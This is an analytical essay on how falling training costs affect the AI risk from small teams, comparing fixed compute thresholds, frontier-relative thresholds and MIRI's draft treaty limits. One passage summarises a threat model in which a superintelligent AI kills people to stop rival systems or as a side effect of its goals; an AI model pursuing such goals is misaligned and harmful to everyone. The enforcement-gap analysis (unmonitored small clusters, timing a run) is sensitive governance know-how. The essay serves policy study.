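# Fixed capability thresholds versus a moving frontier in judging the AI risk from small teams

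## Two ways to measure a small team

Companies build the most capable AI models by running very large calculations on thousands of specialised chips, which only a few can afford, so researchers and officials who fear that a future model could enable a catastrophe have looked mostly at those few. But the cost of building a model with any given ability falls every year, and a group with far less money can later build what only a leading laboratory could build before. A small team, meaning a private group with few people and a budget far below a leading laboratory's, may therefore look harmless or alarming depending on what it is compared with.

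OpenAI's GPT-2 was among the strongest language models when it was trained in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the training cost about $43,000, for seven days on 32 of Google's TPU chips. Using his own training code, nanochat, Karpathy now beats GPT-2's score on a bundle of 22 tests in about three hours on one machine with eight chips, for roughly $73, or about 600 times less. A $73 budget can therefore train a model that would have been near the best in 2019 but is far behind the best of 2026.

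Suppose a team spends the same sum on training every year. The leading laboratories spend far more and keep raising their spending, so the team never builds the best model of its day. Given enough years, though, its unchanged budget buys a model as good as the best one that exists today. The team can't reach the frontier, the capability of the best AI models at a given moment, while the leaders go on training. But if costs keep falling, it may well reach the danger level, the fixed degree of ability at which a model could cause or enable catastrophe, and then the dispute is about the date. This difference matters most to anyone drafting a ban, a national or international regime that prohibits AI development beyond some line and enforces the prohibition, because the drafters have to decide where the line goes and whether it moves.

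### Compute, and what money buys

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, on a large body of data until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that peak speed, which real training runs fall short of, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise.

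A given model gets cheaper to train for two reasons. The first is improvement in hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. Heim and Koessler report that it doubles about every two years for the chips researchers use in machine learning. The second is software progress, often called algorithmic progress, in which better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

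In 2020, OpenAI measured software progress by how much compute it took to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less. Over the same period, Moore's Law, the steady improvement of chips, would have cut the cost of the same amount of compute 11-fold. OpenAI's researchers observed that the two gains multiply, so a developer who benefited fully from both would have paid roughly a 480th of the 2012 price.

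### One curve, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put these pieces into a small formal model. A developer spends i dollars on training compute. The function f_h, hardware price-performance, turns the dollars into a compute budget b, which is a number of operations. The function f_a, algorithmic efficiency, turns the operations into performance p. So

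b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), which together give p = f_a(f_h(i)).

In this model, the combined function f_c gives performance as p = f_c(i), assuming the developer has enough training data. Performance is a precise measurement, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. A capability is defined more loosely, as a kind of real problem that the AI model can solve. Performance rises smoothly, but capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict.

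Both f_h and f_a improve with time, so if more compute yields better performance, f_c(i) rises each year for every sum i. This is the performance effect, in which the same spending buys a better model each year, whether the developer is the richest or the poorest.

The access effect instead holds performance fixed at some level q. Suppose i is the sum that just reaches q this year. Next year i will overshoot q. Since performance rises with spending, a smaller sum will then reach q, and more people have that smaller sum. On a graph with spending along the bottom and performance up the side, the access effect and the performance effect are the same movement of the curve, measured as a shift to the left and a shift upward. The two effects separate only where the curve has gone flat because a task has a ceiling, so access can still widen while performance barely improves. Pilz and colleagues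 mention the recognition of handwritten digits, where classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and the leaders have had almost nothing left to gain.

Pilz and colleagues took the two effects from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), who asked in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* what would happen if machine learning came to need less data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) covers the same two directions empirically, with both the fall in compute needed for a given level of estimated capability and the rise in capability among models that used about the same compute.

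### Three actors reach Capability X

Pilz and colleagues then follow three kinds of developer. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build some AI into their products, can invest significantly but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborative projects. A model has "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level.

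At time 0, nobody's budget is large enough to reach level X. By time 1, efficiency has improved enough for the large investors to reach it, while everyone else's models are better than before but still fall short. The secondary actors reach X at time 2, and an individual can afford to at time 3. By then the large investors and the secondary actors have moved well past X, so the individual is still last, as at every earlier date.

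How much this matters depends on what X is. If X is the ability to write passable marketing copy, time 3 is good news for anyone who wants cheap copy. If X is the ability to design a pathogen, time 3 is the date to worry about. The individual's distance behind the leaders then reduces the danger only if the leaders can use their better models to defend everyone.

This account assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that all actors share equally in efficiency gains, and that nobody can use a model they did not train. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Each change may move the frontier, or it may move the date when a small team reaches a fixed capability threshold.

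The assumption of constant spending is false for the leading laboratories. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. This growth moves the frontier further from a small team, but does not by itself change when the team can afford Capability X. The assumption of equal access to efficiency gains is also false, because leading laboratories have largely stopped publishing their methods. A team without those methods has a worse f_a and reaches Capability X later.

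Dropping the remaining assumption can bring the date forward, even to the present. If a developer publishes the parameters of a model with Capability X, or a thief copies them, a small team has that capability without training anything. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another possible shortcut.

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) model a case in which the leader's spending grows and the small developer's does not. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, software progress makes each operation 2.8 times as effective, and the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6. After five years, a team that started with a thousandth of the leader's budget has about 930 times its original effective compute (compute adjusted for software progress), nearly as much as the leader had at the start. But the leader's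 advantage in effective compute has grown from 1,000 times to some 580,000 times. It is less clear whether the team falls further behind in ability. Gundlach and colleagues expect the leader's performance advantage to shrink eventually, because each further multiple of compute improves performance less.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement about small teams comes from sliding between four quantities.

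A fixed amount of compute, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, is a number of operations, so it measures effort. OpenAI's researchers likened compute in different years to dollars in different years, which need adjusting for inflation. But unlike a dollar, which buys less over time, the same amount of compute accomplishes more.

A fixed capability level is a degree of ability that stays the same as better models appear, whatever it costs to reach. AlexNet's accuracy and GPT-2's test score are examples.

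A line set relative to the frontier moves whenever the leading developers advance. In law it would most likely be a frontier-relative threshold, a compute threshold (a legal line at a stated amount of training compute) set as a fraction of the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives forecasts for such thresholds at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude below the largest model, or roughly a third, a tenth and a thirtieth of its compute.

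The danger level is the fixed capability level that a ban exists to keep out of reach. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) counts a system as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop another system that does, or if somebody could modify it to do either. Under this broad definition, a model may reach the danger level well before it could hurt anyone by itself. Some writers would separately argue that the level rises as society's defences improve.

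The EU's AI Act combines a fixed compute threshold with a frontier-relative definition. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this definition as pointing to a moving set of models, so the threshold would have to move with the frontier. The Act also instructs the European Commission to revise the threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding, since cheaper chips let more people afford to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP but don't change what that model can do.

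### What a compute threshold does over time

A legal compute threshold counts operations, not dollars, so hardware price-performance drops out of the formal model, leaving p = f_a(b). If b stays constant, p rises every year because f_a improves. To keep p constant, a regulator has to lower b, and Heim and Koessler point out that the right pace is that of software progress.

Suppose that software progress halves the compute needed for any given capability each year. This is the slow end of the two- to sixfold yearly range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold. Suppose also that the largest training run uses 10²⁵ FLOP today and grows fourfold a year, the trend since 2010 according to Heim and Koessler. In this example, three rules all start by prohibiting training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

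| Rule | The line after four years | What a run at the line then achieves, stated as FLOP with today's methods |
|---|---|---|
| Constant compute threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Threshold lowered to hold capability fixed | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ |
| Frontier-relative threshold, a tenth of the largest run | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁷ |

If the danger level is the capability that 10²⁶ FLOP would reach with today's methods, the constant threshold lets anyone lawfully train a model at that level after a little under seven years. The frontier-relative threshold allows it after a little over two years, provided that the largest runs keep growing, and the lowered threshold never allows it. The frontier-relative rule does worst here because the permitted number of operations rises while each operation also achieves more.

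People who draft bans know that a fixed compute limit allows more capable models over time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and to monitor it between 10²² and 10²⁴. They expect that by the time such an agreement took effect, a model trained at the upper limit would be more capable than one trained at that limit today, "potentially much more". They say nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they start with low limits and would let the parties change them later.

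Even a compute threshold that is lowered on schedule may become impossible to enforce. Barnett points out that as the compute needed to train a dangerous model shrinks, the training run eventually fits on clusters too small to monitor, and that if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough, governing AI through compute would probably no longer be feasible.

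## What a small team needs under each measure

Suppose a capability today requires a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a small team spends $100,000 a year on training. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run at around a million dollars. If the cost per operation is the same at both sizes, reaching the capability costs about $100 million. The team's annual budget buys 10²³ FLOP today, a thousandth of what it needs.

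Real developers are fairly close to both numbers. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce xAI's model Grok 4. Companies such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research do much smaller runs, training models over the internet on machines in many different places. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest of these runs between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

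### Waiting for a fixed capability to get cheaper

Under the fixed measure, the most important number is catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Estimates differ widely. MIRI quotes a threefold yearly fall from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI gives a best guess of about tenfold when later stages of training are included. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an expected figure of about twentyfold for the coming year, and one way of averaging the data yields the sixtyfold in the title.

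If the requirement falls by a factor a each year, then after t years the run takes 10²⁶/aᵗ FLOP. It gets down to 10²⁴ FLOP after ln(100)/ln(a) years, where ln is the natural logarithm, and to 10²² after twice as long. (These are the two limits in MIRI's draft agreement.)

The team's own compute also grows as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. At that rate, the team's $100,000 buys 10²³ × 1.49ᵗ FLOP after t years. This meets the falling requirement when (1.49 × a)ᵗ = 1,000, or after ln(1,000)/ln(1.49 × a) years.

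| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the run takes 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until the run takes 10²² FLOP | Years until $100,000 buys the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 20× | 1.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the rate, so disagreement about the rate matters most when the rate is low. Raising the rate from 3× to 10× cuts the wait for a 10²⁴ FLOP run by more than two years, while raising it from 20× to 60× cuts it by five months. Epoch AI and MIRI both put the lower end of their 80% intervals at 2×, and at that rate the wait is 6.6 years.

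The rate for chips matters much less. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 1.36 to 1.66, which changes the 4.6 years in the table only to 4.9 or 4.3. But the improvement has been uneven, with price-performance barely rising from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate is also based on what the main buyers pay for chips. A small team would more likely rent them at a price that includes the cloud provider's margin, so it may see the improvement late or only in part.

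Under the fixed measure, the team needs $100,000 a year and has to wait. If it saved the money for a single run instead of spending it every year, it would reach the capability after about 3.7 years at the threefold rate, nearly a year sooner.

### Keeping up with a moving frontier

Under the frontier measure, the compute a small team needs rises with the leaders' compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. (The fourfold trend that Heim and Koessler report starts in 2010.) A team with a constant budget gets 1.49 times as much compute each year, so it falls behind by a factor of 5/1.49, or about 3.4, a year.

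The team would have to multiply its spending by 3.4 every year to keep its training runs at a thousandth the size of the largest. That is about as fast as the leaders' spending grows, since Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training rises 3.5-fold a year. To catch up, the team would have to increase its spending at a faster rate than the richest companies in the field.

The next table compares the two measures. It treats the illustrative 10²⁶ FLOP run as today's largest and shows what one training run would cost in each later year if the trends continued.

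| Years from now | Matching the largest run of the day | Matching today's capability, if compute needs fall 3× a year | Matching today's capability, if compute needs fall 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $340 million | $22 million | $6.7 million |
| 2 | $1.1 billion | $5 million | $450,000 |
| 3 | $3.8 billion | $1.1 million | $30,000 |
| 4 | $13 billion | $250,000 | $2,000 |

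The last row extends these trends for four years, which is too long for a reliable forecast. Growth at the frontier may well slow first. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 has come from longer training runs. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier models will reach that limit around 2027. But a slower frontier would change only the second column.

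### The lag in years

A thousandfold gap in compute can be converted into time. Let F be the size of the largest run today, c the factor by which the largest run grows each year, and s the team's share, so that the team can carry out a run of size s × F.

L years ago, the largest run took F/cᴸ FLOP. Since then catch-up progress has divided the compute needed for that run's capability by aᴸ, so a follower can now match it with F/(c × a)ᴸ. The team is exactly L years behind when this equals what it can afford:

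s × F = F/(c × a)ᴸ, which gives L = ln(1/s)/ln(c × a).

With s = 1/1,000 and c = 5, the lag is 2.6 years if a is 3, 1.8 years if a is 10, 1.5 years if a is 20, and 1.2 years if a is 60. Each further tenfold gap in compute adds about ten months to the lag if a is 3 and about seven months if a is 10.

The lag stays at L only if the team's share stays at s. If the team's budget is constant, its share shrinks each year by a factor of c/h, where h is the yearly improvement in chips per dollar, so its lag grows by ln(c/h)/ln(c × a) years each year. With the figures above, the lag grows by 0.45 years each year if a is 3, and by 0.31 years if a is 10.

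The lag grows by less than one year per year whenever a × h is greater than 1, that is, whenever a given capability is getting cheaper at all. The team therefore keeps advancing even as it falls further behind the frontier. If its best model today matches the frontier of 2.6 years ago, then a year from now the lag will be three years, and its best model will match the stronger frontier of two years before today. After 4.6 years the lag will also be 4.6 years, so the team will have reached today's frontier. This agrees with the figure in the first table.

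Some evidence is available to check the formula, but only from developers much richer than a small team. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses, more speculatively, that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1. For a tenfold gap, the formula gives a lag of ten months at the threefold rate and seven at the tenfold rate. R1 came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview of o1.

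Other observed lags are similar. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a May 2026 finding that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has an October 2026 figure of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. A four-month lag across a tenfold gap would require catch-up progress of 200× a year, the top of MIRI's interval. It's more likely that these developers' training runs are closer in size than their budgets, or that copying from stronger models helps them. For the small team, which faces a thousandfold gap, the formula is an extrapolation.

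### Which way the assumptions err

The formula, like the model of Pilz and colleagues, assumes that everyone has equal access to better software, so it underestimates the lag. If the team's methods need m times as much compute as the leaders' for the same result, the lag grows by ln(m)/ln(c × a) years, so a tenfold disadvantage in software adds as much time as a tenfold disadvantage in chips.

The estimated lag may also be too short because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. The Epoch AI essay describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this pattern holds at much larger scales, which nobody has tested directly, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall quickly while it still takes a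 large run, and more slowly once it takes a small one. A rate of 10× a year measured on big models might then overstate the decline in the last stretch, which is the part that matters to a small team.

Distillation has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that it can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad set of abilities. Adding this saving to a high value of a in the formula could count some of it twice, because the higher estimates of catch-up progress come from comparing released models, some of which already owe part of their efficiency to distillation.

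The formula also assumes that compute multiplied by software determines capability. This is a fair approximation for general ability, but it can make the lag look far too long for a narrow one. Epoch AI gives results for versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's outputs. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, the ones it uses at each step, and scores 97.3% on MATH, a test of mathematics problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The Qwen2.5 version with 7 billion parameters scores 92.8% on MATH but only 49.1% on GPQA. A team that wanted only the mathematical ability could get most of it with a much smaller model.

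Specialised models can take far less compute to train than frontier models. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, a leading predictor of protein structures, which took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. At MIRI's price, that much compute costs $100. Pilz and colleagues suggest that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon. If the dangerous capability came from such a tool, a small team could already afford to train it, and the team's distance from the frontier in general-purpose models would be a poor measure of the risk.

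The formula also treats the largest run as the best model. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 is probably inefficient for its size, so measuring a team against it overstates how far behind the team is.

### What a follower saves, and what it still has to find

The $100 million in the illustration pays for one successful training run. The first developer to reach a capability spends much more, because it doesn't know in advance which methods will work, or whether any will. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

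A follower can skip some of this. It knows that the result is possible, which *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* gives as a reason why catching up may be faster than progress at the frontier. It may also learn the method from papers, gossip, or a new hire who worked on it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

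The saving is only partial. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than the leaders, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. If the illustrative team had to do the same, its $100,000 would cover well under half of its total compute bill, and its date would be later.

A team's other needs, most obviously skilled people, don't shrink just because each FLOP does more. Pilz and colleagues note that large training runs are a hard engineering problem, and that having the compute doesn't guarantee a powerful model. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Three people at $150,000 each would cost the team more than four times what it spends on training. As compute gets cheaper, salaries become most of the budget, unless the members work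 unpaid, as an ideologically motivated group might.

Data needs are harder to judge. Epoch AI's essay suggests that better data, more than better algorithms, may account for most recent software progress. If so, a team gets the full benefit of catch-up progress only if it can get data of similar quality. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including on reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks where a model learns by trial and error. Distillation is the cheap way to get similar data. Epoch AI reports that around 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, are enough to distil R1. But the team must be able to query a strong model, and a leading laboratory can keep its best models to itself. Epoch AI also doubts that distillation can entirely replace reinforcement learning, so the team would probably still have to build some environments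 of its own.

Finally, a small team needs time on the chips. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, the cluster size at which monitoring would start under MIRI's draft agreement, would take 730 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. This assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about the H100's peak speed, so a real run would take longer. At Epoch AI's 2025 figure of $26,000 per chip, the sixteen would cost about $416,000, excluding servers and electricity.

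At that speed, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 200 years. A team that owned only these sixteen chips would finish soonest by waiting before it started, because each year of waiting divides the length of the run by a. If it started after t years, it would finish after t + 200/aᵗ years, which is shortest when the remaining run takes 1/ln(a) years. At the threefold rate, the team should wait 4.9 years and train for eleven months. At the tenfold rate, it should wait 2.7 years and train for five months. The team could therefore reach the capability without new chips in about six years in the slower case, or a little over three in the faster one, but it would need others to keep improving the methods while it waited.

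After training the model, the team still needs chips to run it. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving its products. A small team could run only a few copies of its model at a time. Pilz and colleagues count this among the leaders' advantages, since a large company could run many more copies of its own models in defence. How much protection that offers depends on the harm. An attack on thousands of computer networks at once would probably need many copies working in parallel, while designing a single pathogen might need very few.

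## The case for a fixed danger level

By the formula above, a team with a thousandth of the leaders' compute is one to three years behind them. MIRI's Technical Governance Team sees that lag only as a delay before the same danger arrives. Four of its members, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, wrote the draft international agreement mentioned earlier, which is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI) until it can be done safely. They define ASI as an AI so far beyond human ability that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The definition doesn't refer to any other model, so a system that met it in 2030 would still meet it in 2035, even if much stronger systems existed by then.

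Scher and colleagues mainly fear that the system itself would act against people. Developers don't write a model's goals by hand, and nobody can reliably read them off its parameters. A sufficiently capable system might therefore kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. These dangers don't depend on who trains the system, so they conclude that an ASI built by anyone would threaten everyone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. In their view, a ban on ASI, unlike the treaty, would have to work without a single such failure.

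The same reasoning explains why they take little comfort from other countries being behind. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They also judge the risk from unmonitored chips by their absolute number, not their share of the world's stock. If the world's stock grows tenfold while 50,000 chips stay hidden, the hidden share falls by 90%, but those chips can still train the same model.

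This argument is strongest for a system that nobody could stop once it existed. It is weaker for a model that helps someone attack computer networks, because defenders with better models might limit the damage.

### Why a capability limit becomes a compute limit

If the danger lies in what a model can do, the obvious rule would prohibit dangerous capabilities. MIRI would prefer such a rule, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain the model.

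Barnett explains why containment would be so hard. A leading developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone who has the finished model can run it on only a few, so a small team that obtained a copy would not need to train its own. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also produces many copies, and no known method lets a government prove to a rival that it has deleted them all.

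MIRI's team therefore wants to prevent the training run, and compute is the quantity regulators can limit in advance. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP before starting, and inspectors can check the estimate by monitoring the chips. MIRI admits that compute tracks capability only roughly, so a compute threshold can stand in for the danger level only if somebody keeps checking what a run of that size can achieve.

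To do this, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that the compute threshold be adjusted whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best model needed. They don't want capability tests to trigger the prohibition directly, because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of, but they consider tests good enough for adjusting the threshold.

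### The numbers in the draft agreement

The draft, published in November 2025, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also prohibit post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to declare monitored runs and get approval in advance, and inspectors could pause them.

The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold is just below the compute used to train some near-frontier models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). Scher and colleagues chose it because they don't expect models of that size to be dangerous with mid-2025 algorithms, and because it leaves some room for better algorithms. MIRI calls this a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP isn't enough to train ASI with the methods and data that exist before the agreement.

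The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so governments can't stop people from using them, but they could stop large modifications. The draft treats all further training of a model made before the agreement as post-training, so a team couldn't avoid the 10²³ limit by calling its run something else.

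The lowest line, 10²² FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. A run of that size takes about a week on sixteen H100 chips, and models trained at that scale have so far appeared innocuous. The authorities would also learn from runs above the line how capability per operation was changing. Developers would have to submit their code and data for inspection and use only approved methods, and the agreement's technical body could test the resulting models to decide whether the lines should move. That body could order an emergency change at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

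Scher and colleagues argue that requiring both governments to agree to changes protects the rules against pressure to relax them. But the requirement also makes the rules harder to tighten. As training methods improve, the same threshold allows more capable models, so a veto on lowering it effectively relaxes the rules. The draft tries to avoid this by restricting research into better training methods.

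The idea that the compute threshold would have to fall predates MIRI's draft. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed prohibiting systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those above 10²¹. Article III provides for a review at least once a year, on the ground that dangerous AI "will require fewer computing resources over time". Miotti's ban also covers possession and use, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. MIRI's draft, by contrast, lets people keep using models created before the agreement.

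The two drafts, written about two years apart, both prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, as in the lowest of the estimates above, a run of that size in late 2025 would achieve about what 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have achieved in 2023. The later draft would therefore allow more capable models than the earlier one would have allowed at its start.

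### How long the margin lasts

MIRI assumed in November 2025 that its agreement would take effect in one to two years, and set the threshold low partly to allow for software progress before then. The table shows how much of that margin would be left. It gives the compute a developer would have needed in November 2025 to match a 10²⁴ FLOP run done on the day the agreement takes effect, at the rates of catch-up progress used earlier.

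| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Agreement takes effect after one year | Agreement takes effect after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 10× | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 20× | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 60× | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

After two years at the threefold rate, the line would still be well short of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the twentyfold rate, which MIRI itself expected for the coming year in an analysis published a month after the draft, two years would close nearly all of the gap, and a lawful run could produce a model about as capable as the best of 2025.

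MIRI's post on the thresholds mentioned that recent data pointed to a trend much faster than threefold. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at MIRI, still gave the proposed thresholds as 10²⁴ and 10²² in August 2026, when most of the first year of the assumed delay had passed. MIRI calls the thresholds its current best guess and invites negotiators to change them, so a faster trend is a reason to lower them and doesn't refute the approach.

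The same line began at a five-hundredth of the largest known run. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, it would be at a 12,500th after two years. An official who watched only that ratio would think the rule had become far stricter, even though the models it allowed had become far more capable.

### Superintelligence, or anything better than today

MIRI's post distinguishes between using a compute threshold to prevent ASI and using one to prevent any model from surpassing those that existed before the agreement. Someone worried mainly about job losses might want the second, because even small improvements on current AI could put many people out of work.

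Both aims use a fixed capability level. In the second, "today's frontier" means the frontier on a particular date, so it does not move if somebody later trains a better model. That level has the advantage of being known, because the best existing models can be tested, whereas nobody knows how capable a model can be before it becomes unacceptably dangerous.

MIRI chooses the first aim. It wants people to have the most advanced AI they can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, and it hopes that the best existing models are below the unacceptable level. In November 2025 it judged that frontier models weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense. But it thought they might be close, because AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and because anecdotal evidence suggested that AI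 was speeding up research inside those companies. Since MIRI doesn't know how far above the frontier the danger level is, it recommends staying below the frontier as a precaution.

So for now, the two aims lead to the same kind of threshold. But new evidence that the danger level was far above the best models of 2025 would give MIRI a reason to raise the threshold, while someone who wanted to halt all progress would have no such reason. Scher and colleagues also describe conditions under which governments might lift the restrictions altogether, such as several years of proven success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but the existence of better models elsewhere is not one of them.

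### Two problems with cheaper training

Barnett's *The Closing Window* asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. It distinguishes two problems that arise as training becomes more efficient.

An unchanged threshold eventually permits a catastrophically dangerous model, even if inspectors watch every large data centre. Governments can fix this by lowering the threshold, though each reduction also prohibits more harmless training runs.

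The second problem is that the dangerous run eventually fits on a cluster that nobody monitors. Lowering the legal limit doesn't help, because the run may already be illegal and inspectors still can't see it. Governments would have to monitor smaller clusters instead.

According to Scher and colleagues, data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find, and intelligence services can probably locate those with about 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find those with 1,000, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The draft would still require monitoring for any cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents. MIRI concedes that clusters of that size probably can't be monitored reliably, so enforcement would be a problem from the first day.

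Even perfect enforcement of the cluster limit would leave a gap. The draft would let someone keep sixteen H100s without monitoring, and these could perform 10²³ operations in about ten weeks, ten times the threshold at which a developer must declare a run. A cluster that small makes a 10²⁴ FLOP run impractical, but a patient team could still carry out a sizeable undeclared run.

Scher and colleagues point out that if compute needs fall threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor also has to fall threefold a year for the checks to stay as effective. A limit of sixteen H100-equivalents would fall to about five after one year, just under two after two, and roughly 0.6 after three. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach the level of an ordinary home computer after 3.5 to 4.6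 years at the threefold rate, or about two years at the tenfold rate.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of MIRI hope that consumer computers could be exempt from monitoring, except where sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little compute. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

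A government could later lower a threshold or inspect more buildings, but it couldn't make people forget an efficient training method. Barnett therefore rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, while he considers untracked chips difficult but not impossible to recover. This is also why he counts a system that can substantially speed up AI research as catastrophically dangerous. Such a system could find more efficient methods and so bring both problems forward while running on very few chips.

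A commenter on MIRI's post on the LessWrong forum thought it possible that 10²⁰ FLOP would be enough for ASI, in which case the training would take 27 hours on a single H100. The commenter argued that the plan should be designed so that nobody has to enforce such a limit. This possibility is a serious problem for any compute threshold, including a lowered one. MIRI's proposal can work only if the danger level is still expensive to reach when the agreement starts and restrictions on research keep it expensive.

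### The harmless work it would stop

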